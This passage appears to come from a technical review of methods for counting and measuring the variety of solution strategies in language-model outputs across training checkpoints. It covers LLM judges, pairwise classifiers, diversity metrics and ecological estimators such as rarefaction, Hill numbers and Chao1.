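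Strategy counts from different papers are therefore not comparable. For monitoring, a team needs to apply the same counting rule to every checkpoint, including the reference. A coarse rule can miss the loss of useful variants, while the count under a fine rule may change when only routine algebra does, so recording both counts seems worthwhile.

### A judge that sorts the whole set

The simplest way to count strategies is to show a judge all the samples for a problem and ask it to assign each one a group number. Orney and colleagues do this for eight samples in one query. Their judge, a 4-billion-parameter model, first writes a few words about each sample's overall method and key steps, then assigns the number.

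Hu and colleagues use a judge larger than the model under study, for instance a 72-billion-parameter judge for a 7-billion-parameter model. The judge first writes out its criteria and explains its grouping in prose. A second query extracts the groups, and a third turns them into a list with one number per sample. The prompts repeatedly instruct the models to check the total number of solutions, presumably because judges leave some out.

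The size of the query depends mostly on the length of the traces. Eight traces of up to 4,096 tokens make a query of at most about 33,000 tokens, but Hu and colleagues allow some models 20,480 tokens per trace, which raises the maximum to about 164,000. A hundred traces of that length could exceed two million tokens. A team would then have to sort them in batches and match the groups across batches, which adds a source of error.

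A related problem arises when the judge sorts each checkpoint's samples separately. Group 1 at one checkpoint then has no connection with group 1 at the next, and a judge that chooses its own criteria may choose different ones each time. The count can stay at three while one strategy replaces another. Putting samples from both checkpoints into one query, in mixed order and without labels, avoids the problem.

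Yang and colleagues provide the most detailed comparison of model judges with people, though for a slightly easier task. Their two judges, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash, matched one solution at a time to a list of human strategies, so they did not have to decide how finely to distinguish strategies. The table gives raw agreement and Cohen's kappa, which rescales agreement so that 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

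| Comparison | Cases | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people, on whether a strategy is present | 180 | 93.3% | 0.87 |
| Two judges, on the strategy label | 924 | 85.4% | 0.81 |
| People and judges, on the strategy label | 261 | 84.7% | 0.79 |

The last row covers only solutions on which the two judges had agreed. These should be the easier cases, but people still chose a different label for about one in seven, so agreement between judges is not enough to show that a label is right.

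A labeling error changes the count only if it removes a strategy or creates a false one. If ten samples share a strategy and a judge assigns one of them to another existing strategy, the count stays the same. If the judge does this to the only sample of a rare strategy, the count drops by one, and if it labels a sample of a common strategy as a new strategy, the count rises by one. Labeling errors therefore affect rare strategies most, and these are also the strategies most likely to disappear when a model's search narrows.

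*Beyond Mode-Seeking RL* (Ahmadi, Parthasarathi and Cui, 2026) uses GPT-5.4 as a judge instead of counting strategies. The judge sees two sets of 16 answers from different models, in random order, and picks the set with the wider range of methods. This avoids drawing exact boundaries between strategies, but it doesn't measure how much wider the range is, and the result is often a tie. When the paper compared correct answers to competition problems from its trained model and the base model, the judge declared a tie on 82.5% of problems, picked the trained model on 12.4% and picked the base model on 5.1%. The difference was significant, but it rests on about a sixth of the problems.

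### A classifier that compares pairs

A smaller model can learn to classify whether two samples are equivalent, and software can then use those classifications to group the samples. Li and colleagues trained one such classifier for everyday prompts and another for mathematics.

For everyday prompts, the classifier was trained on existing human labels for pairs of responses to 1,000 prompts and tested on labeled pairs from another 100. It agreed with people on 78% of the test pairs, more than general-purpose models, including GPT-4o and o1-mini, that received a written definition of equivalence. However, the labels recorded whether a second response adds anything substantially new, which is not quite the same as whether it uses another strategy.

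For mathematics, the researchers collected solutions from eight models, and another language model, Llama-3.3-70B, labelled pairs of them. The trained classifier matched Llama's labels on 89% of 200 held-out pairs. That figure measures how well the classifier imitates Llama, so it isn't necessarily better than the 78%. If Llama consistently labels a change of notation as a change of strategy, the classifier will learn the same error and still score well.

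Each comparison takes little compute once the classifier exists, but n samples make n(n − 1)/2 pairs: 28 for eight samples, 496 for 32 and 4,950 for 100. More pairs also mean more errors. At 89% accuracy, the classifier will misjudge about three of the 28 pairs for eight samples on average, and if errors were independent, it would get all 28 right only 4% of the time.

### Verdicts that contradict one another

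Pairwise verdicts can be inconsistent even when each is sensible. Suppose a fifth solution to the absolute-value problem locates the crossings by sketching the graphs of both sides, which are V-shaped with corners at 1/5 and −2/3. The interval solution matches the sign-case solution, since both work through cases according to sign. It also matches the graphical solution, since both divide the number line at the same two points. But the sign-case and graphical solutions share neither feature, so they don't match, and no grouping is consistent with all three verdicts.

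Clustering forces a consistent answer, and the method of clustering determines which one:

- **Chains.** If any chain of matches connects two solutions, they share a group. The three solutions form one group.
- **All pairs.** A group may contain only solutions that all match one another. There are two groups, and the interval solution could go in either.
- **Representatives.** The software compares each new solution with one stored example per group. If the interval solution comes first, both others match it and there is one group. In any other order there are two.

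Using representatives needs far fewer comparisons, but the count then depends on the order of the samples. When the classifier makes errors, chains tend to give counts that are too low, and requiring all pairs to match tends to give counts that are too high. For example, suppose 16 solutions form two groups of eight, and the classifier has an independent 2% chance of wrongly matching each of the 64 pairs across the groups. There is then a 73% chance of at least one false match, which is enough to merge the groups when chains are used. The all-pairs rule prevents that merger, but if the classifier also has an independent 2% chance of wrongly separating each pair within a group, each group has a 43% chance of splitting.

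A judge that sorts the whole set never returns contradictory verdicts, because it assigns each sample to exactly one group. But it still has to choose a group for the interval solution, and that choice may depend on the order of the samples. Shuffling the samples and repeating the query gives a rough measure of how stable the count is.

### A parser for programs and equations

When the samples are programs, a parser can turn each one into a syntax tree, which records how its loops, conditions and function calls fit together. Software then discards comments, renames the variables in a standard way, and either checks whether the trees match exactly or counts the edits needed to turn one into the other. This method takes very little compute and gives the same result every time.

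The errors occur because differences in structure don't always match differences in strategy. Rewriting a "for" loop as a "while" loop changes the tree but not the algorithm. Conversely, two programs can have nearly identical trees but use what a programmer would call different algorithms. For example, two programs that explore a network may differ only in whether they take the next location from the front or the back of a list. Taking it from the front gives breadth-first search, which visits nearby locations before distant ones, while taking it from the back gives depth-first search, which follows one path as far as it goes.

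Equations raise the same difficulty in a simpler form. In the earlier pen problem, one strategy computes 12 ÷ 3 × 2 and the other 2 ÷ 3 × 12. A parser that records only the operations gets "divide, multiply" for both, so it can't distinguish them. A parser that also records the numbers separates the two strategies and correctly groups differently worded solutions that count packs of three. But if the software simplifies the expressions first, both become 8 and the strategies again look identical.

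A parser applies its rule without mistakes, so a check against human judgment has to test the rule itself. Programmers or mathematicians can label pairs of solutions as the same strategy or different ones, to show whether structural differences match their judgment. The method works only on output that a parser can read, which excludes a trace that argues from symmetry in ordinary prose.

### The comparison with human solutions

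A raw count cannot show whether three strategies is many or few for a given problem, so Yang and colleagues compared models with a human inventory. They collected the solutions that members of the Art of Problem Solving, an online mathematics community, had posted for 80 American competition problems. They included some problems with only one posted solution to see whether models would find others. Human coders grouped the posted solutions into 217 strategies, an average of 2.7 per problem.

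Four leading models of the time each received every problem once, with a request for several distinct strategies and a definition of "distinct."

| Model | Distinct valid strategies | On the human list | Share of the 217 | Not on the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 184 | 150 | 69.1% | 34 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 152 | 128 | 59.0% | 24 |
| GPT-5.4 | 151 | 130 | 59.9% | 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 110 | 100 | 46.1% | 10 |

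High accuracy did not guarantee many distinct strategies. All four models solved at least 95% of the problems when the prompt asked for a single solution. Claude's accuracy fell to 86% when it had to give several. This partly explains its low count, because invalid solutions are excluded. But it also gave fewer strategies per problem solved, about 1.6 compared with 1.9 to 2.3 for the others.

The gap between models and people is harder to interpret. The human list pools the work of many contributors, while each model gave one response per problem, so the gap does not show that a model knows fewer strategies than a typical strong solver. Part of the gap comes from having few samples. On a subset of 20 problems with 55 human strategies, DeepSeek covered 28 after one run and 38 after three, though no model covered more than 39.

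The test also differs from the sampling a monitoring team would do. When a model lists several strategies in one response, the earlier ones are in its context, which can help it avoid repeating them. Independent samples don't share a context, so a model might list four strategies on request and still use the same one in nearly every trace.

Hu and colleagues instead measured coverage over repeated samples. They compared a 7-billion-parameter model before and after training that rewarded rare strategies. They drew 32 samples for each of 20 competition problems and matched the correct ones to the three to five human methods for each problem. After training, coverage was higher on four problems and unchanged on the other 16. On one geometry problem, it rose from two of five methods to all five. Four problems is a small basis for a general claim, but the comparison shows which methods the model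 gained.

### What the human list adds and what it misses

The main benefit of an inventory is that it gives strategies fixed names. Yang and colleagues' four models together covered only 175 of the 217 strategies on the human list, although they produced 225 distinct valid strategies in total. Comparing the totals alone would have hidden this gap. The models missed 42 human strategies, including 15 in geometry but only one of the 37 in algebra. Fixed names also let a team comparing checkpoints see when a new strategy has replaced an old one and left the total unchanged.

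The other 50 strategies were valid but absent from the list, and 36 of them were in combinatorics or probability. One problem asks for the probability that a walk of eight coin tosses, one step right for heads and one step left for tails, reaches position 4 at some point. The human solutions count cases in various ways. Gemini used the reflection principle, which mirrors the part of a path after it first reaches 4. This matches the paths that reach 4 and end below it one-to-one with the paths that end above it. There are 9 paths that end above 4, so the total is twice 9 plus the 28 that end on 4, or 46 of 256. The reflection principle is a standard tool in probability, so Gemini was applying a known method that the forum's solutions had missed.

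Coverage of the human list does not count such solutions. If training moved a model from a listed strategy to an equally good unlisted one, coverage would fall even though the model's range had not narrowed. Coverage can also be misleadingly high, because the forum's solutions are public and may have been in the models' training data. A model may then reproduce the listed strategies for well-known problems but show less range on new ones.

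Building the list also takes a lot of work, because people have to read and group the solutions to every problem, and few tasks outside competition mathematics have a public archive of alternative solutions. Teams can add valid strategies to the list as they find them in model samples, but they then have to rescore earlier checkpoints, because the older samples may already contain those strategies.

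## How well automatic metrics track changes of strategy

Counting strategies requires a judge or human readers. Self-BLEU and embedding dispersion take much less effort to compute, so a monitoring team might want to use them instead. This works only if sets of samples with more strategies reliably get higher diversity scores, which several research groups have tested.

### An early test on stories and dialogue

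*Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation* (Tevet and Berant, 2020) tests diversity metrics in two ways, using story endings, replies to online comments and completions of three-word prompts. In the first test, language models wrote sets of ten responses at temperatures from 0.2 to 1.2, and Tevet and Berant correlated each metric with the temperature. In the second, crowd workers wrote five responses that differed as much as possible in content, then rephrased one of them five times to make a set that varied in wording but not in content. In one rephrased set, all five replies to "So what did I miss in the first 20 minutes?" amounted to "not much".

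The table gives the range of rank correlations over the three tasks.

| Measure | With temperature | With variety of content |
|---|---|---|
| distinct-n | 0.76 to 0.91 | 0.33 to 0.57 |
| Embedding dispersion (Sentence-BERT) | 0.65 to 0.80 | 0.59 to 0.77 |
| Human ratings | 0.69 to 0.81 | 0.63 to 0.85 |

Distinct-n tracked changes in temperature more closely than human raters did, but it was much worse at detecting variety of content. Tevet and Berant inferred that temperature mostly changes wording. Raising the temperature is therefore a poor way to validate a diversity metric, because a metric that measures only wording will pass the test.

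Embeddings did almost as well as human raters on these short texts. This may not hold for solutions to the same mathematics problem, which are longer and have far more in common with each other than replies to a comment do.

### Human labels for pairs of solutions

The most direct test on mathematics is *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* The researchers took 20 problems from MATH, a collection of competition problems, and selected four pairs of correct, model-written solutions for each. Two of the 17 annotators, all with at least a bachelor's degree in an engineering-related field, labelled each pair as using the same strategy or different ones. Strategies counted as different if they diverged meaningfully in at least one of three respects:

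- the mathematical tools, such as algebra or geometry
- the way the solution sets up the problem, such as defining an auxiliary function or substituting directly
- the viewpoint, such as coordinate geometry or classical geometry without coordinates

The two annotators agreed on 64 of the 80 pairs (80%), and the researchers settled the other 16. The researchers' preliminary labels marked half the pairs as using the same strategy, so two people guessing would agree about half the time. Agreement of 80% therefore corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.6. The two people who checked Yang and colleagues' solutions for particular strategies had a much higher kappa, 0.87, perhaps because a named strategy is easier to recognise than a difference between two solutions.

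A judge based on GPT-5.2 matched the final labels on 85% of pairs, including 62 of the 64 on which the annotators had agreed but only six of the 16 disputed ones. A second judge, Claude Sonnet 5, also reached 85%, matching 57 of the agreed pairs and 11 of the disputed ones. The GPT-5.2 judge is very reliable on pairs where annotators agree but of little use for settling disputed ones. Its instructions are to merge solutions when a distinction is ambiguous, because judges in early trials had split solutions over notation and formatting.

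### Set-up text and paraphrases

The researchers compared the human labels with two metrics, the cosine distance between embeddings and the bigram distance. For two solutions with bigrams A and B, the bigram distance is

d = 1 − |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Both metrics sometimes rated solutions with the same strategy as different and solutions with different strategies as similar. In one example, two solutions used the discriminant of a quadratic but differed in their algebra, while a third used another method with similar notation. Both metrics put the two discriminant solutions further apart than one of them and the third.

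One cause is set-up text that nearly all solutions share. Another problem in the paper is to find the length of an angle bisector in a triangle with sides of 9, 12 and 15. An 8-billion-parameter model produced six correct solutions, of which four used a formula for the bisector's length, one used Stewart's theorem, and one used the law of cosines. But all six first applied the same theorem to divide the opposite side into lengths of 5 and 4 and ended with 4√10, so they differed only in the middle.

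To measure this overlap, the researchers took each word in a problem's correct solutions, calculated the share of those solutions that contained it, and averaged the shares over all the words. The median for the 20 problems was 61.2%. On problems above the median, both metrics were much worse at separating same-strategy pairs from different-strategy pairs. Besides set-up text, the 61.2% reflects everyday words such as "the" and, when most solutions use one strategy, the vocabulary of that strategy.

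The other cause is paraphrase. The researchers rewrote each solution three times at each of two levels. Light rewriting changed only local wording or notation, such as by turning y = mx + b into mx − y + b = 0. Heavier rewriting also changed the presentation, such as from verbose to compact. Even light rewriting pushed same-strategy pairs further apart than the original different-strategy pairs, and heavier rewriting added little to that distance.

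An example shows how the two causes combine. Suppose each solution has 100 distinct bigrams, with 60 in set-up text that is identical across solutions and 40 in the part that describes the strategy. Suppose also that two solutions share 20 of those 40 if they use the same strategy and 5 if they use different ones.

| Pair | Text compared | Shared bigrams | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same strategy | strategy part only | 20 | 0.67 |
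| Different strategies | strategy part only | 5 | 0.93 |
| Same strategy | whole solution | 80 | 0.33 |
| Different strategies | whole solution | 65 | 0.52 |
| Same strategy, set-up reworded | whole solution | 60 | 0.57 |

Adding the set-up text narrows the gap in diversity score between the same-strategy pair and the different-strategy pair from 0.27 to 0.19. If one set-up in the same-strategy pair is then reworded so that only 40 of its 60 bigrams still match the other solution's, that pair scores as more diverse than the different-strategy pair.

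### Metrics designed for mathematics

Two metrics try to avoid these problems by extracting the reasoning before comparing it. The simpler one is distinct equations, which Wu, Li and Liu (2024), in *Progress or Regress?*, introduced to study models that train repeatedly on their own solutions. Software extracts every equation from a set of solutions and computes

distinct equations = number of different equations / total number of equations

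Counting distinct equations ignores the surrounding prose but is still sensitive to notation. If one solution to the earlier absolute-value problem reaches 16x² − 22x − 3 = 0 and another writes 16x² − 22x = 3, they count as different equations unless the software first puts them in a standard form. *DIVE* (2025) uses a variant that counts distinct sequences of equations instead of single equations, so the order of steps matters, but rearranging one equation still creates a new sequence.

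*DIVE* reports that its training method raised diversity on all eleven metrics tested, including n-gram, embedding and equation metrics. More varied wording and notation could raise most of these metrics at once, so their agreement is weaker evidence of more varied strategies than it seems.

Reasoning path divergence, or RPD, goes further. As Ju, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Path Divergence*, define it, a language model first summarises each solution in three to five steps. The prompt tells the model to leave out particular numbers but be specific about the method. Software then embeds the steps and, for every step aᵢ of the solution with fewer steps, finds the closest step bⱼ in the other solution, and the metric averages these distances over the m steps:

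RPD = (1/m) · Σᵢ minⱼ [1 − cos(aᵢ, bⱼ)]

Embeddings of full solutions barely distinguished one solution from another. Over 8,986 pairs of long solutions, most cosine distances lay between 0 and 0.04. For a problem about finding the constant term of a sum of products of polynomials, one solution expands everything, while another multiplies only the constant terms. Their embedding distance was 0.015, below the median for all pairs, but their RPD was higher than that of 87% of pairs.

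Ju and colleagues then used each method to pick the most diverse pair of solutions for each of 100 problems, and a judge decided whether the two solutions used different strategies.

| Method of choosing the pair | Pairs with different strategies |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 27% |
| Embeddings of full solutions | 40% |
| A language model reading all the summaries | 44% |
| Embeddings of summaries | 48% |
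| RPD | 53% |

Summarising accounts for most of the improvement over full-text embeddings, and comparing step by step adds five points. The same model wrote the summaries and acted as the judge, so anything it tends to miss when summarising may also affect its verdicts. The judge was also instructed to look for differences within a shared overall strategy, which is a fairly fine-grained criterion.

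RPD doesn't remove set-up steps, because a summary of the triangle problem would still include dividing the side into 5 and 4. If two of three steps match closely, at a distance of 0.05, and the decisive one is at 0.50, the RPD is only 0.20. RPD also doesn't count extra steps in the longer solution, so it is close to zero when one solution has three steps and another has the same three plus a new idea.

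RPD and self-BLEU can rank the diversity of two models differently. Ju and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of a 4-billion-parameter model on a single solution per problem and another on three randomly chosen solutions per problem. They compared the models' correct solutions to test problems that the models solved in 2 to 12 of 16 attempts. The model trained on three solutions per problem was less diverse as measured by 100 minus self-BLEU (32.5 against 35.3), but slightly more diverse as measured by average RPD (15.6 against 15.2).

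### Sets with more and fewer strategies

Monitoring requires scores for whole sets of samples, so *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* also tests metrics on sets. The researchers chose problems with at least three workable strategies and drew 32 solutions per problem from each of three base models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The GPT-5.2 judge grouped the correct solutions by strategy. Software then formed two sets of four solutions from the same model, with one more strategy in the first set than in the second, and checked which set each metric scored higher.

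Concordance is the share of comparisons in which the set with more strategies gets the higher score. The researchers made 500 comparisons per problem and averaged the results over problems. A metric that ignored strategy would score about 50%. The comparisons fall into three tiers, with the solutions spread as evenly as possible over the strategies:

| Tier | Strategies compared | Solutions per strategy | Same-strategy pairs, out of six | Problems per model |
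|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | one against two | 4 against 2+2 | 6 against 2 | 102 to 178 |
| 2 | two against three | 2+2 against 2+1+1 | 2 against 1 | 92 to 112 |
| 3 | three against four | 2+1+1 against 1+1+1+1 | 1 against 0 | 57 to 60 |

The researchers tested bigram distance, self-BLEU, cosine distance, distinct equations and RPD. All five did well in the first tier, but their concordance dropped substantially in the second and third. Results were similar with sets of six solutions and on other mathematics benchmarks. Four other embedding models, two of them built for code, showed the same drop. The paper reports that the conclusions held when Claude Sonnet 5 replaced GPT-5.2 as the judge.

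The researchers attribute the drop to surface diversity, which is already high when both sets contain several strategies. Part of the drop probably comes from the design of the test. Moving from one strategy to two changes four of the six pairs from same-strategy to different-strategy, while each later step changes only one pair. If a metric averages distances over pairs and its random noise is equally large in every tier, the signal in the later tiers is a quarter as strong as in the first. A concordance of 80% in the first tier would then fall to about 58% in the others, even if the metric judged individual pairs equally well throughout. A monitoring team can't avoid this effect, because losing one of several strategies also changes few pairs in its samples.

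A separate test on single pairs avoids the problem by measuring how often a metric places a different-strategy pair further apart than a same-strategy pair. Cosine distance was the weakest metric for all three models, and bigram distance was the strongest for two of them. RPD was no better than bigram distance, even though it uses summaries and a step-by-step comparison. Bigrams also worked better than three- or four-word sequences.

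The success of bigrams is surprising, because embeddings did better than n-grams in Tevet and Berant's test and in Ba and colleagues' step-replacement experiment. The likely reason is that the same-strategy texts were produced differently. In those two experiments, people or a model had deliberately reworded them, which removes the overlap that n-gram metrics rely on. Here both solutions came from ordinary sampling of one model, which tends to reuse phrases when it reuses a method, so shared wording is evidence of shared strategy.

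That clue is less useful for monitoring. The concordance test always compares sets from the same model, but a monitoring team compares checkpoints whose style may have changed during training. Even the good results in the first tier may therefore overstate how well the metrics would work in monitoring.

### Missed losses and false alarms

For any metric that averages distances over pairs, the score depends on three quantities:

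average distance = d_same + q · (d_diff − d_same)

Here d_same is the average distance between pairs with the same strategy, d_diff is the average distance between pairs with different strategies, and q is the share of pairs with different strategies. Only q measures the spread of strategies. For example, d_same might be 0.50 and d_diff 0.60.

| Change between checkpoints | Score before | Score after |
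|---|---|---|
| Two equally common strategies become one | 0.550 | 0.500 |
| Three equally common strategies become two | 0.567 | 0.550 |
| A strategy used in 10% of samples disappears, leaving one | 0.518 | 0.500 |
| Two strategies remain, but all distances shrink by 0.05 | 0.550 | 0.500 |
| Two strategies become one, but all distances grow by 0.05 | 0.550 | 0.550 |

The metrics are best at detecting the first change, in which a model that divided its attempts between two strategies settles on one. They may miss the next two changes, because the scores fall only about a third as much and sampling noise could hide the drop. Losing a rare strategy affects few pairs of attempts, even though it can be the strategy an overseer most wants to keep.

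In the fourth row, a more uniform style causes a false alarm, lowering the metric exactly as much as losing half the strategies does. This could happen when training teaches a model to restate every problem in the same way or use a fixed layout. In the last row, more varied wording hides a real loss. The same researchers found this pattern in training runs that rewarded textual diversity.

How often each case occurs depends on how many strategies a model had at the start. For a 3-billion-parameter base model, the GPT-5.2 judge found an average of 2.3 strategies in 16 correct solutions, and the Claude judge found 2.1. On many of these problems, losing a strategy would therefore leave only one, which favours the metrics if the model used both often. These problems were selected for having several strategies, and on less selected problems the model may have only one to begin with. Ju and colleagues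 examined 1,600 problems with at least ten model-written solutions each, and their judge found essentially one strategy on 58% of them.

A team can estimate how sensitive its metric is to wording by having another model paraphrase the reference checkpoint's samples and recomputing the score. Paraphrasing keeps the strategies the same, so any change in the score comes from wording. A fall of similar size at a later checkpoint is therefore not good evidence of narrowing. Replacing both checkpoints' samples with short summaries of method before embedding them should also help, given the improvement from 40% to 48% in Ju and colleagues' test. Even with both steps, a steady score doesn't rule out narrowing, so the team would still need to count strategies at regular intervals.

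All these results on strategy come from mathematics, where a final answer is easy to check and people can often name the method. The human labels cover only correct solutions to 20 problems, and the concordance test relies on a judge's groupings, so the judge's errors affect its results. The models in that test had at most 32 billion parameters and no reasoning training, so their solutions were probably much shorter and tidier than the traces of current reasoning models. Yang and colleagues' annotated solutions from GPT-5.4 and three other leading models would allow a similar test on stronger systems, with human-defined strategies in place of a judge's groupings.

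## Adjusting for sample size and task difficulty

Even a judge that labels every solution correctly can count only the strategies that appear in the sample. The count depends on how many samples the team draws and how often the model solves the problem. A change in either can change the count while the model's choice of strategies stays the same, so the team has to correct for both before concluding that a lower count means a narrower search.

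### Four strategies at two checkpoints

Suppose a problem has four workable strategies. At the reference checkpoint, the model's correct solutions use them with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. At a later checkpoint, the probabilities are 0.90, 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01. All four strategies remain possible, but 16 correct samples will contain an average of 3.78 distinct strategies at the first checkpoint and 2.16 at the second.

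These averages follow from a short calculation. A strategy with probability p is absent from N independent samples with probability (1 − p)^N, so

expected strategy count at N samples = Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)^N]

At the later checkpoint, the rarest strategy is absent from 85% of batches of 16, and even the second most common is absent from 37%.

Whether the search has narrowed depends on how much weight the rare strategies should get. Ecologists have the same problem with rare species, and they often use a family of measures called Hill numbers. Haegeman, Hamelin and colleagues (2013), in *Robust estimation of microbial diversity in theory and in practice*, give the definition for any order α:

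D_α = (Σ pᵢ^α)^(1/(1 − α))

At order 0, every strategy counts equally, so D is the number of strategies. At order 1, D is the limit of the formula, which equals the exponential of the entropy. At order 2, D is one divided by the probability that two random samples share a strategy. If S strategies are equally common, D equals S at every order, so it can be read as an effective number of strategies.

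| | Reference checkpoint | Later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Hill number, order 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Hill number, order 1 | 3.60 | 1.51 |
| Hill number, order 2 | 3.33 | 1.23 |
| Expected strategy count at 16 samples | 3.78 | 2.16 |

Order 0 is relevant to whether the model could still produce a strategy at all. Orders 1 and 2 better reflect the variety an overseer gets from a handful of proposals, and by those measures most of the variety is gone. The Vendi score is also an order-1 Hill number, but it allows partial similarity between samples instead of sorting them into fixed groups.

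In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) used the order-1 Hill number to measure the variety of factual claims in the output of 27 language models. A count of distinct claims ignores how often a model makes each one. Entropy accounts for frequency but is logarithmic, so a model with twice the entropy is not twice as diverse. The order-1 Hill number also accounts for frequency, and it doubles when the effective number of claims doubles.

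### Equal sample sizes

The expected count rises with the number of samples at both checkpoints, but much faster at the first.

| Correct samples | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference checkpoint | 3.33 | 3.78 | 3.96 | 4.00 |
| Later checkpoint | 1.68 | 2.16 | 2.76 | 3.31 |

A team with eight samples from the reference checkpoint and 64 from the later one would expect counts of 3.33 and 3.31, and would conclude that nothing had happened. The standard remedy, rarefaction, reduces the larger sample to the size of the smaller one. The team can draw many random subsets and average their counts, or calculate the average exactly. If nᵢ of the M samples use strategy i, then

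rarefied count at N = Σ [1 − C(M − nᵢ, N) / C(M, N)]

Rarefaction estimates how many distinct strategies would appear in a smaller random subset of the samples. It applies the pass@k formula to each strategy, with "uses strategy i" in place of "is correct", and sums the results. If 64 samples split 58, 4 and 2 over three strategies, the expected number of strategies in a subset of 16 is 2.13.

*Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* samples 64 attempts per problem at a temperature of 1.0 and uses this formula to estimate the number of strategies in 16 correct solutions. GRPO training lowered the average estimate from 2.30 to 1.79 for a 3-billion-parameter model and from 1.96 to 1.76 for a 7-billion-parameter one.

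The number of samples, N, can change which model looks more diverse. For example, one model might split its samples evenly between two strategies, while another uses a favourite 90% of the time and ten others 1% each. The first model has the higher expected number of distinct strategies at N = 4 (1.9 against 1.4), but the lower one at N = 64 (2.0 against 5.7). Plotting the count for every N up to the smaller of the two models' sample sizes is therefore safer, as *Anchorless Diversification for Parallel LLM Ideation* (2026) does with the diversity of pools of generated ideas.

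Not every metric needs rarefaction. *More Is Not More* (2026), a study of simulated opinions, rarefies its cluster counts and Vendi scores, which grow with the number of samples, but not its average pairwise distance. The average distance estimates the same quantity at any sample size, and a larger sample only makes it less noisy. The study averages the rarefied scores over 30 random subsets of each set, but it draws the smallest set's subsets with replacement. Each of these subsets omits more than a third of the samples on average and repeats others, which lowers that set's score. Using the whole smallest set would avoid this.

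Entropy is also too low in small samples, because missing strategies contribute nothing to it. In 16 samples, the entropy of the four-strategy example averages 1.18 at the reference checkpoint instead of the true 1.28, and 0.33 instead of 0.41 at the later one. The two errors are about the same size, so they nearly cancel when the checkpoints are compared at equal sample sizes. They don't always cancel so well. *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that rarefaction greatly weakened the link between entropy and sample size in its data but didn't remove it, and that the form of the remaining link depended on the sample size chosen.

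### Estimating what the samples missed

Rarefaction discards data and gives no information about strategies that never appeared. Several estimators use the strategies that appeared only once or twice to estimate what was missed. In these estimators, f₁ is the number of strategies seen exactly once in n samples, and f₂ is the number seen exactly twice.

The Good–Turing estimate of the unseen mass, the combined probability of strategies not yet seen, is f₁/n, where f₁ is the number of strategies that appear exactly once in n samples. If we set aside each sample in turn, its strategy is missing from the others in exactly f₁ of the n cases, so f₁/n should be close to the chance that one more sample shows a new strategy.

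The estimate is accurate on average but unreliable for any one problem. At the later checkpoint in the example, it averages 5.1% for 16 samples, while the true unseen mass averages 4.9%. But if a batch splits 14, 1 and 1, the estimate is 2/16, or 12.5%, although the only unseen strategy has a probability of 1%. About 19% of batches contain only the favourite strategy, which makes the estimate zero even though the other three strategies have a combined probability of 10%. A team should therefore average the estimate over many problems and not use it to decide whether a single problem needs more samples.

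McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, ran into the same extremes when they grouped answers by meaning. They first used the Good–Turing estimate to calculate the total number of groups as kn/(n − f₁), where k is the number seen. This formula adds nothing to k if no group is a singleton and divides by zero if every group is. To handle these cases, they added a second estimate based on how strongly the answers entail one another. Using ten samples per question, they compared entropy estimates with a reference value computed from 100 samples and the model's own probabilities. Their corrected entropy had a smaller error than the uncorrected one in all 20 combinations of model and dataset. *Mind the Unseen Mass* (2026), which combines similar methods, also reports gains mainly at the smallest sample sizes. Both studies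 concern answers to questions, so it is unclear how well the corrections work for strategies.

Coverage, which is one minus the unseen mass, offers another basis for comparison. Wright and colleagues point out that equal sample sizes can mislead: 1,000 claims may exhaust what a repetitive model has to offer but only scratch the surface of a varied one, which makes the gap between them look too small. They estimate coverage with a refinement of Good–Turing,

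coverage = 1 − (f₁/n) · (n − 1)f₁ / [(n − 1)f₁ + 2f₂]

and reduce every model's set of claims to the lowest coverage that any model reached.

When each problem has only a few strategies, matching samples by coverage instead of size changes the strategy counts little. In the four-strategy example, 16 samples cover 97.5% of the probability at the reference checkpoint and 95.1% at the later one. Cutting the reference sample to 12 makes coverage about equal and lowers the expected count at that checkpoint only from 3.78 to 3.63. Coverage estimates are also coarse with so few samples, since each additional singleton moves them by up to about six percentage points. Equal sample sizes are therefore more practical for strategy counts.

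Chao1 estimates the total number of strategies, including those not yet sampled. It adds f₁²/(2f₂) to the number observed, where f₁ is the number of strategies seen exactly once and f₂ the number seen exactly twice. *Convergence of Chao Unseen Species Estimator* (Rajaraman, Chandra and colleagues, 2020) explains that the same ratio, computed from the expected values of f₁ and f₂, never exceeds the expected number of unseen types, so Chao1 should be read as a lower estimate. It in effect assumes that the unseen strategies are about as common as the rarest ones observed.

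Chao1 can't be computed when no strategy appears exactly twice, because f₂ is then zero. This happens in 75% of batches of 16 at the later checkpoint. Rajaraman and colleagues analyse a version that replaces f₂ with f₂ + 1. For the batch that splits 14, 1 and 1, it estimates two unseen strategies and five in total, one more than exist. So an estimate that is low on average can still be too high for a particular batch.

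Larger samples do not fully solve the problem. Haegeman and colleagues took a soil sample of 26,079 bacteria from 2,880 species and built three hypothetical communities, with 10,000, 100,000 and a million species, that fitted the sample equally well. The sample could not distinguish them because the extra species were too rare to affect it. Chao1 can even rank communities in the wrong order. In another of their simulations, it estimated that one community had almost ten times as many species as a second, when the first actually had a twentieth as many. The researchers recommend Hill numbers of orders 1 and 2 instead, which rare species barely affect.

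Rajaraman and colleagues make the total number of types well defined by assuming a minimum probability for each type. A monitoring team can similarly state how common a strategy must be for its absence to be meaningful. With 59 correct samples, the team has a 95% chance of seeing a strategy at least once if the model uses it 5% of the time. If the model uses it 1% of the time, the same chance requires 299 correct samples.

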